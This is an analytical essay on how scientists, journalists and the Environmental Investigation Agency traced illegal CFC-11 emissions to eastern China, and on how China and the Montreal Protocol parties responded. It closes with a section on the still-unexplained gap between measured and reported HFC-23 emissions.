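New York Times reporters heard much the same account from factory owners in Xingfu, a town in Shandong province with around 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment (Buckley and Fountain, 2018). Their article appeared in June, two weeks before the EIA's full report. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, said of himself and other small manufacturers: "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent." He said nobody had told them until the previous year that it damaged the atmosphere. During the interview, four officials walked in and ordered his factory to close.

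Price may not fully explain why manufacturers used CFC-11. Stephen Andersen, a former US environmental official who had served on one of the Protocol's advisory committees, told the reporters that some legal alternatives were cheaper. Small manufacturers seemed not to know about them, or did not want to pay to convert their equipment.

The most valuable evidence in the article came from Chinese officials' documents. A Shandong environment office wrote in 2016 of "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11. A year later Shao Changying, an environment official in the province, wrote that the foam industry was still using a large volume of it, and blamed the soaring price of HCFC-141b. By 2015, Shandong had closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical in about two years. According to a court verdict, a plant made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months before officials shut it in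 2012, and dumped waste that killed fish at nearby farms.

Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) places that plant's production between November 2011 and October 2012. All the parties together reported only about 300 tonnes of CFC-11 production for 2012, so their reports cannot have included this factory's full output. Provincial officials therefore had proof of large unreported production years before the scientists noticed anything in the air. That information did not reach the treaty's records, and the published accounts do not make clear whether Shandong officials failed to tell the national government or the national government failed to tell the Secretariat.

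### Working backwards from the wind

While the EIA was telephoning factories, atmospheric scientists were checking the records of stations closer to the suspected source. Most stations in North America and Europe had readings that fitted slowly declining emissions nearby, but two stations in East Asia did not. Gosan, an AGAGE station on South Korea's Jeju Island, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island where the country's National Institute for Environmental Studies takes measurements, are both downwind of mainland China for part of the year. When polluted air passed over them, CFC-11 concentrations spiked, and the spikes had grown since 2013, as several of the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*.

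A larger spike means that either emissions upwind have risen or the wind has changed. To distinguish between the two, scientists use inverse modelling, which estimates where emissions came from and how large they were from measured concentrations and weather data. They first subtract the background, the concentration in clean air, to find how much nearby sources added.

They then use a computer model and weather records to trace the path of the air that reached the station at a given hour. The resulting map, called a footprint, shows how strongly emissions from each place would have affected that reading. *New CFC-11 emissions identified from China* (Rigby, 2019) includes such a map for one day in December 2014, made with a model from the UK's Met Office.

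The last step is to find the emissions that best explain all the readings together. A simple case with invented numbers has one station and two regions, A and B. On Monday the wind blows mainly from A, and the footprint indicates that every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted there adds 0.4 ppt to the reading, while the same amount from B adds 0.1. On Tuesday the wind shifts and the two numbers swap. The station measures an excess of 4.5 ppt on Monday and 3.0 ppt on Tuesday. With A and B standing for emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

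- Monday: 0.4 × A + 0.1 × B = 4.5
- Tuesday: 0.1 × A + 0.4 × B = 3.0

The two equations have only one solution, in which A emits 10,000 tonnes a year and B emits 5,000. The method works because the wind changed. If the air had crossed both regions in the same proportions on both days, the second equation would have added no information, and the scientists could have calculated only a combined figure. Errors in the weather model also affect the result. If the model overestimates by a fifth how much of the emitted gas reaches the station, the calculated emissions will be about a sixth too low.

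A real calculation has thousands of readings and a map with many squares, and no set of emissions fits every reading exactly. Scientists therefore usually begin with a first guess for each square and let a computer adjust the guesses until it has made this sum as small as possible:

- Σ (measured − simulated concentration)² ÷ (expected error)² + Σ (emissions − first guess)² ÷ (uncertainty of the guess)²

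The first half penalises emissions that do not fit the measurements. The second half keeps the computer from assigning implausible emissions to one square to explain a single odd reading. If air from a place rarely reaches a station, changing that place's emissions barely affects the first half, so any figure the map gives for it stays close to the first guess and is not a measurement.

Rigby, Park and colleagues applied this approach to the Gosan and Hateruma records in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, published in *Nature* on 22 May 2019. Four research groups made the calculation with different models. They concluded that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The region's emissions had more than doubled. In all four models the largest increases were in Shandong and Hebei,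 two of the provinces where the foam industry is concentrated. With so few stations, the researchers could not reliably locate the sources more precisely.

The uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes is one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true rise has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes, and a 95 per cent chance of being between about 1,000 and 13,000. The study was therefore much stronger evidence that emissions from the region had risen than of how much they had risen.

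Rigby and colleagues also argued that the gas came from new production. Rigby told Caixin that demolition of old buildings was too small a source, because emissions in eastern China had risen more in four or five years than demolition had been forecast to add worldwide over about 20. Later measurements of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, strengthened the case. Plants that make CFC-11 can leak it, and Chipperfield and colleagues reported that eastern China's emissions of it rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, and then fell back. Leaks from foam in old walls would not produce that pattern. But carbon tetrachloride has other sources too, so its rise alone does not prove that factories were making CFC-11.

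### The emissions nobody located

Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China. They found no significant increase in any other East Asian country, or anywhere else that stations could detect regional emissions, and nobody has located the source of the rest of the rise.

Whether a source can be located depends mainly on geography. A plume thins out as it travels, and eventually it raises the background concentration only slightly. The remote stations of the global networks can detect that increase but cannot trace it to a source. Locating a source takes frequent measurements a short way downwind, and few places have them. According to the researchers, they would have missed sources a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, as well as sources in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. Chance therefore played a large part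 in the success of 2019, since the Gosan and Hateruma stations were not built to monitor foam factories in Shandong.

The share of the rise that had not been located may also be smaller than it seems. Chipperfield and colleagues later attributed 60 ± 40 per cent of the rise to eastern China, which could mean anything from a fifth to all of it. The Environmental Investigation Agency was therefore too confident when it argued, in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, that the remainder demonstrated a lack of monitoring elsewhere. Monitoring elsewhere was certainly lacking, but some of the remainder could be error in the estimates.

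If the remainder is real, Chinese exports are one possible source. A trader had told the EIA that sellers could export CFC-11 without a licence once they had mixed it into the white agent, and that nobody could then test for it. UN figures cited by Caixin show that China exported 415,000 tonnes of one group of foam ingredients and 128,000 tonnes of another from 2012 to 2016. Those totals include legal goods, and nobody knows how much of them contained CFC-11. In 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes and eastern China's by about 10,000, so emissions from the unlocated sources seem to have fallen at the same time. The timing suggests that those sources were connected to China, though the uncertainties are large enough that the drop elsewhere might not be real.

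### China's objections

On the last day of the Vienna meeting in July 2018, China's delegate denounced the EIA for distributing its report there. Yang, who attended, quotes the UN's record of the speech. The delegate said the EIA's data were uncorroborated and came from unreliable sources on social media, and asked the other parties to condemn the publication of "baseless accusations against a fellow party". The delegation also called the EIA's methods of collecting evidence illegal. It spoke respectfully of the *Nature* paper, but suggested that scientists could informally warn the countries concerned before publishing.

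China had looked into 19 enterprises that the EIA had named. It reported no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, was waiting for test results from one, and was still investigating the other nine. The EIA had sent the names of the last nine on 6 July, three days before it published, which gave the authorities little time to check them.

The complaint about corroboration was fair in July, when the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) had mostly the word of salespeople, who may exaggerate. The EIA partly answered it in November with *Tip of the Iceberg*, for which independent laboratories tested polyurethane foam from companies it had investigated earlier. Caixin reported that the samples came from three companies and that all of them contained CFC-11. The tests confirmed what those companies had told the EIA's investigators, but did not address whether the investigators had broken Chinese law.

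The larger claim, that most of the industry used CFC-11, remained unproved. China's nationwide inspections in 2018 found the chemical at 10 of 1,172 enterprises, compared with 18 of the 21 firms that the EIA reached. Neither proportion is a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because the EIA's firms were not a random sample and some of them had described how they hid their materials from inspectors.

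Chinese officials and experts also disputed the 2019 study. Liu Youbin, a spokesman for the environment ministry, said that earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use in foam. Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be wrong by nearly 50 per cent. That is only slightly more than the uncertainty Rigby and colleagues had stated. Even if the true figure was half as large, eastern China had still added 3,500 tonnes a year of a chemical that almost nobody was allowed to make. And if the model had misjudged the spread of the gas by the same proportion every year, the error would have changed the size of the rise but could not have created it.

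Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, argued more convincingly that because foam releases its gas slowly, 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions implied that factories were using tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Caixin put the figure at about 70,000, more than China's production quota for HCFC-141b. Hu asked who could be using so much. His reasoning about quantities was sound, but experts later accepted numbers of this size. The Ozone Secretariat has given an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of additional production a year worldwide for 2013 to 2018. The Protocol's technical panel considered insulating foam the most likely use, but nobody has published an account of where all the CFC-11 went.

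By 2021 the scientific dispute was largely over. The assessment by Chipperfield and colleagues attributed a large part of the rise to eastern China and gave new production and use as the cause. Yao co-wrote it, and Hu sat on its advisory group.

### What each group of outsiders supplied

| | Quantity | Place | Firms and use | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montzka and colleagues, May 2018 | Global rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year | Probably eastern Asia | None | None |
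| Buckley and Fountain, June 2018 | 1,100 tonnes from one closed plant | Mainly Shandong | Small foam users and closed producers | Price and supply of HCFC-141b |
| Environmental Investigation Agency, July 2018 | Rough estimate of 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year | Ten Chinese provinces | 18 companies, for foam; a few named to China as producers | Price, better foam, weak enforcement |
| Rigby and colleagues, May 2019 | Regional rise of 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year | Eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei | None | None |

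The EIA's investigators had no reason to telephone foam makers until the scientists' first paper appeared. They gave China the first company names about five weeks later, while the regional study took a year. China dismissed what salesmen had said on the telephone, but measurements from two countries, analysed by four research groups, were much harder to dismiss, and they did not depend on anything the companies had told the EIA.

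The outsiders learned less about who made the CFC-11 than about who used it. Avipsa Mahapatra, who leads climate work at the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), told Caixin that by June 2018 the agency had a list of a few companies in China that were producing CFC-11 and had given it to the Chinese government. According to the EIA's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*, traders said that some companies made their own CFC-11 and that others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations. One supplier mentioned producers who moved often to avoid inspectors, and another mentioned unlicensed factories in Inner Mongolia.

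## How China and the treaty's parties responded, 2018 to 2021

The parties first discussed the unexplained CFC-11 in July 2018, when the working group that prepares their decisions met in Vienna. The Protocol's scientific panel warned that if emissions stayed at the level of 2014 to 2016, the ozone layer would recover nine years late worldwide and 30 years late over Antarctica, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 July 2018* (2018). The technical panel, TEAP, knew of at least one trading website that advertised CFC-11 to foam makers in China and the Middle East, but it did not know whether the offers were genuine or whether anybody had bought any. TEAP's members are volunteers who advise on technology, and their role does not include questioning suspects.

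Samoa's delegate said that the efforts of small island states would be wasted if large producers did not comply, and Micronesia's called for an investigation on the ground. Japan's delegation warned that it might struggle to keep up its payments to the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still making CFC-11. By the end of the week, some 60 parties had backed a US draft decision that named no country and mainly called for more evidence. Many delegates thought it wrong to focus on one party, since cheap CFC-11 and a black market might be a wider problem. Their caution was understandable because the regional study that pointed to eastern China was still ten months away, but The New York Times had already quoted Shandong officials' accounts of illegal production.

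### What China's inspectors found

China told the Vienna meeting that its first checks did not support the EIA's claims. Its environment ministry then searched much more thoroughly, inspecting 1,172 companies across the country between August and October 2018. Yang reports that the inspectors found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and identified two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes.

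Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, so the 29.9 tonnes seized equalled about a day and a half of the increase. The comparison may be unfair, because inspectors can usually seize only what is on the premises that day. The illegal plant that officials closed in 2012 made about 100 tonnes a month, and if it shipped its output weekly, a surprise visit would have found no more than about 23 tonnes. It is harder to explain why China's total was only three sites, even after a second campaign in 2019. The Ozone Secretariat has estimated additional worldwide production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, which would have taken 33 to 58 plants the size of the one closed in 2012.

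Inspectors had trouble finding illegal CFC-11 partly because they were used to a different kind of company. China has about 50 firms with quotas to make ozone-depleting substances, and officials visit them often. The illegal producers were small and hidden, and their customers were scattered among thousands of foam makers. To find CFC-11 at a foam factory, an inspector had to test the ready-mixed white agent. Officials who thought CFC-11 had disappeared had neither the equipment nor a procedure for this test.

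The inspectors also came late. The press had been reporting on Chinese CFC-11 since June, and one company had told the EIA that local officials telephoned before inspections. Production may have dropped even before that. Factories usually make carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 together with CFC-11, and both can escape during production. Eastern China's emissions of these two gases fell one to two years before its emissions of CFC-11, which scientists who analysed the records from Gosan and Hateruma took as a sign that production had declined during 2017 and 2018. The scientific panel also told delegates in 2019 that the factories might be thousands of miles from where the CFC-11 reached the air.

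The atmospheric measurements make it hard to accept Yang's view that the three small sites are a sign that there was no widespread return to making CFCs. At 7,000 tonnes a year, eastern China's extra emissions from 2014 to 2017 came to 28,000 tonnes, more than 900 times what the inspectors found at the two sites, not counting any CFC-11 still in the foam. The same inspection system had missed the practice for years, so its failure to find more factories is weak evidence that there were no others.

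### Two decisions that named nobody

When the parties met in Quito in November 2018, China's delegation reported on the inspections, said that some enterprises had faced justice, and conceded that its system for monitoring these substances was "extremely weak". The US delegate complained that outsiders had discovered the increase although the Protocol was responsible for monitoring emissions, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Canada's delegate mentioned action by the Implementation Committee as one option. The parties instead adopted the decision they had drafted in Vienna, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat as *Decision XXX/3*. They asked the scientific panel to report on the emissions and TEAP on their possible sources. They also asked all parties to tell the Secretariat about any "potential deviations from compliance" that could have contributed to the increase.

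Tina Birmpili, the head of the Secretariat, told the Vienna meeting that illegal production or use of CFC-11 "demands decisive action" (IISD, 2018). Her staff had no power to take such action. The parties asked them to collect whatever data governments chose to send by March 2019 and to write an overview of how the Protocol and the Fund check compliance. The parties also let the Secretariat draw up to $616,058 from its cash balance for several extra activities, including a workshop on CFC-11.

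The working group met again in Bangkok in July 2019, less than two months after *Nature* published the study that traced the emissions to eastern China. China's delegate said that Chinese foam makers were not using CFC-11 as a blowing agent, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 July 2019* (2019). Her statement was hard to reconcile with the findings of China's own inspectors, who had found it at ten companies the previous autumn, unless she meant that the use had since stopped. She also invited the panels' experts to visit Chinese plants. Kuwait's delegate objected to holding all developing countries responsible for the actions of a few, and Australia's warned against "globalizing the enforcement issue of one or two countries". A smaller group discussed the matter in four sessions but produced no draft decision.

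By the time the parties met in Rome that November, preliminary data showed emissions were falling. According to EIA (2019), some delegates wanted to concentrate on reforming the treaty's procedures, while others wanted answers about the illegal production. The US delegation asked whether China had amended its yearly reports to include the CFC-11 its factories had made, and what it had done about the companies that used the chemical. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2019* (2019) records both questions but no direct answer to the first.

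Delegates spent much of the last day debating whether the decision should name a country, and it named none. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, the parties asked "any party" that learned, from information on CFC-11 emissions, that it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances to the Secretariat without undue delay. They also reminded each other to correct old reports when new data became available and to report even unintended production. Each party could judge for itself whether it had learned that it was over its limit, so the parties were still relying on the self-reporting that had already failed.

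### China's reforms

China's government made substantial changes to its domestic enforcement. In January 2019 the environment ministry instructed six agencies to develop the capacity to detect ozone-depleting substances in industrial products. It also set up a hotline and paid rewards for information. In its second national inspection campaign, from June to August 2019, it again sent officers to every province. Over the two campaigns, officers used portable detectors to test products from more than 1,000 foam makers and suppliers of foam ingredients.

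Chinese regulations punished production without a permit, but apparently it was unclear whether this covered a chemical for which the state no longer issued permits. In September 2019 the ministry ruled that it did. It published an official method for testing industrial chemicals in 2021, and in 2024 the government substantially raised the penalties and added new offences. China also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, which illegal plants need to make CFC-11. This was probably one of the more useful changes, because the factories that supply carbon tetrachloride are larger and easier to find than the workshops that might divert it.

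Yang considers the long-term problem unsolved. He says the system had relied on quotas and registration, with little independent checking, and that a country with so much of the world's production still needs its own strong monitoring network.

### How far emissions fell

In February 2021 *Nature* published two papers on the decline, one for the world and one for eastern China. The scientific panel had delayed its own report to include them. The main figures, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year, are:

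| | Before the rise | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 54 ± 3 (2002–2012) | about 70 | about 52 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 (2008–2012) | about 15 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

World emissions in 2018 were still 70,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, so almost all of the decline came in a single year. Chipperfield and colleagues attributed 60 ± 30 per cent of the decline to eastern China.

A return to the old level does not prove that all illegal production had ended, because emissions before 2013 were already higher than scientists could easily explain. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that emissions in 2019 were between 1,000 and 50,000 tonnes above what the bank from before 2010 should have released. That range is wide enough that production might have almost stopped or continued on a large scale. EIA (2021) rightly reminded the parties that July that nobody knew the exact scale of the unexpected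 emissions or the size of the bank.

The damage to the ozone layer was small because the emissions were high for only a few years. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated the total unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 at between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. The lower figure counts only what exceeded the trend of 2002 to 2012, and the higher one counts everything above the leakage that TEAP had expected from the bank. Scientists usually measure recovery as the return of ozone to its 1980 level. Every extra million tonnes of CFC-11 delays that date by about three years worldwide, which gives:

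- lower estimate: 0.12 million tonnes × 3 years = about 0.4 years
- higher estimate: 0.44 million tonnes × 3 years = about 1.3 years

The estimated delay over Antarctica is 0.5 to 3.1 years. The panel had warned of a 30-year delay in 2018 because it assumed that emissions would stay high.

Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will further damage the ozone layer as the gas leaks out. The amount of CFC-11 stored in foam in eastern China may have been as much as 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before emissions rose. If all of that extra gas escaped, it would delay the ozone layer's global recovery by about another four months.

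### Why China faced no formal case

The parties never formally found China in non-compliance over CFC-11. Nobody entitled to open a case seems to have done so. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of the four meetings in 2018 and 2019 mention no complaint by a party and no referral by the Secretariat.

The scientists' evidence did not suit such a case well, because they had estimated emissions rather than production, and the scientific panel told delegates in Bangkok that it did not know where factories were making the CFC-11. But China's inspectors had found it being made at two sites. North Korea was once found in non-compliance for exceeding its HCFC production limit by 0.01 ODP-tonnes. The 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 count as 29.9 ODP-tonnes, nearly 3,000 times North Korea's excess.

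China might have had a technical defence for the 29.9 tonnes, because that amount might have cancelled out in the yearly figures if officials destroyed it by an approved method. That defence would not have covered the 1,100 tonnes from the plant closed in 2012, most of which had presumably gone to customers. Lack of evidence therefore explains only part of the parties' restraint.

Timing and politics probably mattered more. In July 2018, when the evidence was weakest, delegates chose a general response. By the time the evidence was strong, China had begun to cooperate and emissions were falling. Many delegates also saw themselves as an "ozone family". One said in Bangkok that families are tempted to hide a relative's wrongdoing from outsiders, and hoped that parties would learn to trust each other enough to admit mistakes.

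At the same meeting, North Korea's delegate said that UN sanctions were blocking the money the country needed to meet its HCFC limits. The matter had already gone to the Implementation Committee, whose president said it would consider the case further only if North Korea broke those limits. China's case had not come before the committee, even though inspectors had already found illegal factories there.

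### Did cooperation work, or did the parties avoid their own procedure?

Some observers considered the outcome a success for the treaty. A member of TEAP's task force on CFC-11 argued that international pressure and China's domestic action were the main reasons for the fall in emissions, in *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. A formal case would probably have ended with a plan of action and an offer of help, because the Implementation Committee treats most cooperative countries that way. China produced much of such a plan without a formal case, and Yang notes that its measures covered everything the EIA had recommended. China's angry reaction to the EIA in Vienna suggests that a formal accusation might have made it less forthcoming.

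Public exposure, as well as quiet diplomacy, contributed to this outcome. Before 2018, provincial officials closed illegal plants as they found them, with little publicity, while the region's emissions doubled. The national inspections began only after a paper in *Nature*, a newspaper investigation and a campaign group's list of companies had made the matter public. China then cooperated with the treaty's other parties, which did not accuse it, but outsiders had already accused it by then.

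Neither the diplomats nor the outsiders can take all the credit for the decline. If production was already falling in 2017, part of the decline came before anyone outside China had published an accusation. Shandong officials were writing about illegal CFC-11 by 2016, and local enforcement may have begun to reduce production. The measurements cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of the 2018 publicity, because they are yearly averages and much of the gas escapes from foam after a delay.

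The charge that the parties avoided their own procedure is largely correct, and they mainly lost information by doing so. The Implementation Committee could have asked China how much CFC-11 its factories had made and in which years, who had bought it, and whether any had gone abroad. China could have refused to answer or kept inspectors out, but its refusal would have been on record. Instead, the US delegation asked some of these questions in a meeting, and the parties then adopted a decision that did not require China to answer them. The NRDC article predicted that nobody would ever have a complete picture of what had happened, though it attributed this to gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

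China had good reasons to act regardless of which procedure the parties chose. The known offenders were small private businesses, some hidden from the authorities, and they were undercutting companies that kept to their quotas. The government could prosecute them without admitting that it had done anything wrong. It would have had much more to lose from an investigation if a ministry or a large state company had been making the gas.

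China's reputation was also at stake. It had an unbroken record of compliance with the best-known successful environmental treaty, and as the largest producer of these chemicals it would be the first suspect whenever an unexplained gas appeared. In September 2019 Shandong, the province at the centre of the scandal, held a well-publicized event for International Ozone Day whose theme was cracking down on illegal production. China invited the EIA to the event, 14 months after its delegation had denounced the EIA's report.

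The other parties had some financial leverage. China had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, and Japan, one of the donors, warned in both 2018 and 2019 that its contributions might fall if the parties did not resolve the matter. The Fund's Executive Committee, which approves its spending, asked China for a progress report and received a detailed one in late 2019, without anyone having opened a non-compliance case. The report described the inspections, the three illegal production sites and the plans for monitoring.

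## HFC-23: a gap between reports and measurements that remains open

CFC-11 emissions fell within two years of the first paper in *Nature*. But since 2015, the same networks of stations have recorded far more HFC-23 than governments report. The parties have discussed this gap every year since 2023, and in September 2026 their own experts still could not explain about 10,000 tonnes a year.

### An unwanted gas and a vague duty

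Over a century, one tonne of HFC-23, or trifluoromethane, warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It stays in the air for 228 years on average. About 95 per cent of the HFC-23 that industry generates is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, according to Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. Factories make HCFC-22 by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine, and HFC-23 forms when the reaction replaces all three. The Protocol is phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant but does not limit its use as a feedstock for Teflon and similar plastics. Feedstock made up more than four-fifths of the 1,175,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 that parties reported producing in 2023, so the phase-out will not stop factories from generating HFC-23.

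The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy, "to the extent practicable", the HFC-23 that their factories generate while making HCFCs or other HFCs. The duty began in January 2020, or on ratification for parties that joined later. By the end of 2023 it bound every country that reported making HCFC-22 and generating HFC-23.

The parties have never defined "practicable". In response to questions for Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, said in 2025 that her office would consider the duty met if a party reported destroying some HFC-23 at each plant. Avipsa Mahapatra of the Environmental Investigation Agency argued that "practicable" means technically feasible, regardless of cost. In the projects it pays for, the Multilateral Fund limits a plant's HFC-23 emissions to 0.1 per cent of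 the weight of its main product. US law sets the same limit.

These readings require very different amounts of destruction. In 2023, parties reported that their plants had generated HFC-23 equal to about 2.1 per cent of HCFC-22 output, so meeting the Fund's limit means destroying roughly 95 per cent of it. Incinerators can destroy 99 per cent or more. On Seki's reading, a plant that burned a small fraction and vented the rest would also comply.

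### What the stations measured

The mass balance that scientists used for CFC-11 is more reliable for HFC-23, because so little of the gas breaks down. The average concentration in 2023 was 36.8 ppt, up 0.97 ppt in a year. One ppt of HFC-23 weighs about 12,300 tonnes, if the gas is spread evenly through the atmosphere. A rough estimate for the year is then:

- increase in the atmosphere: 0.97 × 12,300 = 11,900 tonnes
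- destroyed in the atmosphere: 36.8 × 12,300 ÷ 228 = 2,000 tonnes
- emissions: 11,900 + 2,000 = 13,900 tonnes

*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Protocol's scientific panel, used a more detailed model to estimate emissions at 14,200 ± 700 tonnes. HFC-23's atmospheric lifetime is uncertain, but a lifetime a quarter shorter would raise the estimate by only about 700 tonnes. From 2012 to 2024, a satellite instrument measured HFC-23 concentrations rising by 1.03 ppt a year at high altitude, close to the 1.07 ppt a year measured at ground stations.

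Governments' reports to the Protocol and to the UN climate convention accounted for only about 2,000 of those 14,200 tonnes. The panel estimated the 2023 gap at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes.

Newer figures show a similar gap. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), citing the scientific panel's 2026 assessment, puts emissions at 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in each of the years 2022, 2023 and 2024, down from a peak of 17,000 ± 1,000 in 2018 and 2019. Under the Protocol, parties reported emitting 959 tonnes in 2023 and 1,003 tonnes in 2024. They also reported generating about 24,000 tonnes a year, so by their figures only 4 per cent escaped from their plants.

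Adam and colleagues used the Gosan station in South Korea, which had helped to locate the CFC-11, to estimate emissions by region. About 40 per cent of the world's HFC-23 emissions in 2023 came from eastern China. The table sets the regional estimates beside what each party reported for that year:

| Party | Plants covered | Reported (tonnes) | Measured (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 (eastern China only) |
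| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 230 ± 20 |
| Japan | 4 | 0.04 | 100 ± 70 (western Japan only) |
| North Korea | 1 | 8.4 | 10 ± 10 |
| United States | 10 | 43.5 | no estimate |
| India | 5 | 0 | no estimate |
| Russia | 2 | 0 | no estimate |
| Mexico | 1 | 0.004 | no estimate |

The two columns differ in scope because measurements include HFC-23 from every source, while parties must report only what escapes from plants making HCFCs and HFCs. That could explain much of the gap for South Korea and Japan, where the amounts are small. In north-western Europe, too, scientists measured about 150 tonnes, while governments had reported 20 to the climate convention. China's gap is at least 4,700 tonnes, and Montzka and colleagues (2025) calculated that it made up 40 ± 10 per cent of the global gap. Measurements from a station in Guangzhou, in southern China, gave a consistent but less certain figure of 6,700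 ± 3,100 tonnes for 2021 and 2022.

### Where the missing tonnes could come from

Some HFC-23 forms in the air when newer refrigerants break down. In 2024 the scientific panel thought this might supply up to 430 tonnes a year. Two laboratory studies then found that the key reaction yields very little HFC-23, so the panel halved its upper limit to 215 tonnes, less than 2 per cent of emissions.

Other industrial processes and uses could supply more, but still too little to close the gap. TEAP estimates their total at 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year. The largest is probably the step that turns HCFC-22 into the ingredients of Teflon, at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. HCFC-22 plants also sell hydrochloric acid as a co-product, and HFC-23 dissolved in it can escape far from the plant. If the acid contained 0.02 per cent HFC-23 and nobody treated it, about 700 tonnes would escape. Semiconductor factories emitted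 about 92 tonnes in 2020. Hu Jianxin of Peking University, who has found small amounts of HFC-23 at other kinds of chemical plant in China, told Inside Climate News that many such sources could add up to "a big figure". That is possible, but TEAP looked for a source that had started or grown sharply around 2015 and found none.

Adding these sources to what parties reported for 2024 gives 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes, which leaves the 10,000 or so that TEAP cannot explain.

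Producers out of range of any station are a more serious possibility. Adam and colleagues calculated that 8,300 ± 1,700 tonnes of the 2023 emissions came from outside the part of East Asia that Gosan covers. Scientists have no recent regional estimates for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. But these five countries declared only about 7 per cent of the HFC-23 generated that year, or 1,700 tonnes. Even if they vented all of it, most of the 8,300 tonnes would remain unexplained unless they generated far more than they declared. Emissions could also come from the western and southern parts of China that Gosan does not cover, since China generated 79 per cent of the declared total.

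Unlicensed plants might also be making HCFC-22 as a refrigerant and venting the HFC-23 by-product. Chinese authorities have found a few such cases. By-product rates range from 1 to 4 per cent, so generating 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 would require making at least 250,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in secret, more than a fifth of declared world production. Refrigerant eventually leaks, and measured emissions of HCFC-22 from all sources are only about 300,000 tonnes a year. Illegal plants may therefore explain part of the gap, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it.

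Known plants that destroy less HFC-23 than they report could account for the whole gap. Parties reported preventing about 23,000 tonnes of emissions in 2023 by destroying HFC-23 or using it as feedstock, and the gap is a little under half that amount.

The timing supports this explanation. From 1995 to 2014, reports and measurements differed by only 700 tonnes a year on average. In those years a UN scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, let companies in developing countries earn credits for destroying HFC-23, and had the destruction verified. The market for the credits ended in 2015. China then reported treating 45 per cent of the HFC-23 from its HCFC-22 plants that year and 99.8 per cent by 2018. Emissions from eastern China should have fallen sharply, but they were 5,800 tonnes in 2015 and still averaged 5,100 tonnes a year from 2021 to 2023. Adam and colleagues concluded that if HCFC-22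 plants are still the main source in China, those plants must be destroying less HFC-23 than China reports.

Incinerating HFC-23 costs $5 to $9 per kilogram, which gives plants a motive to vent it instead. Venting 10,000 tonnes a year would save $50 million to $90 million. But nobody has published evidence from inside a plant that its incinerator stood idle, and TEAP's experts told the parties in 2025 that any link with the end of the credits was speculation. Measured emissions are only about half of what they would be if all the HFC-23 escaped, so plants are certainly destroying a good deal of it.

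China's figures are hard to reconcile with the measurements. In September 2026, its vice-minister for the environment, Xu Bijiu, said the country had destroyed 17,000 tonnes a year over the past five years, as a Chinese state news site reported in *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre* (2026). Adding the 5,600 tonnes measured from eastern China gives 22,600 tonnes, but China declared generating only about 19,300 in 2023. Either one of the three figures is wrong, or more than 3,000 tonnes came from sources outside the declared total.

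The error may be unintentional. TEAP could not establish that all parties use the same method or count the same sources, or fully explain why average emissions per plant differ so much between countries. The 2024 reports average 41 tonnes per plant for China, 6 for the United States and zero for India. For 2021, Russia reported no emissions under the Protocol but about 1,100 tonnes under the climate convention, perhaps because some parties do not account for destroyed HFC-23 when they report to the convention.

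Plants could also be underestimating how much HFC-23 they generate. If the true rate in 2023 was 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output instead of 2.1, they made about 11,000 tonnes more than they declared, enough to explain the gap even if they destroyed every tonne they said they did. However, estimates built on similar rates matched the measurements until 2014, which weakens this explanation.

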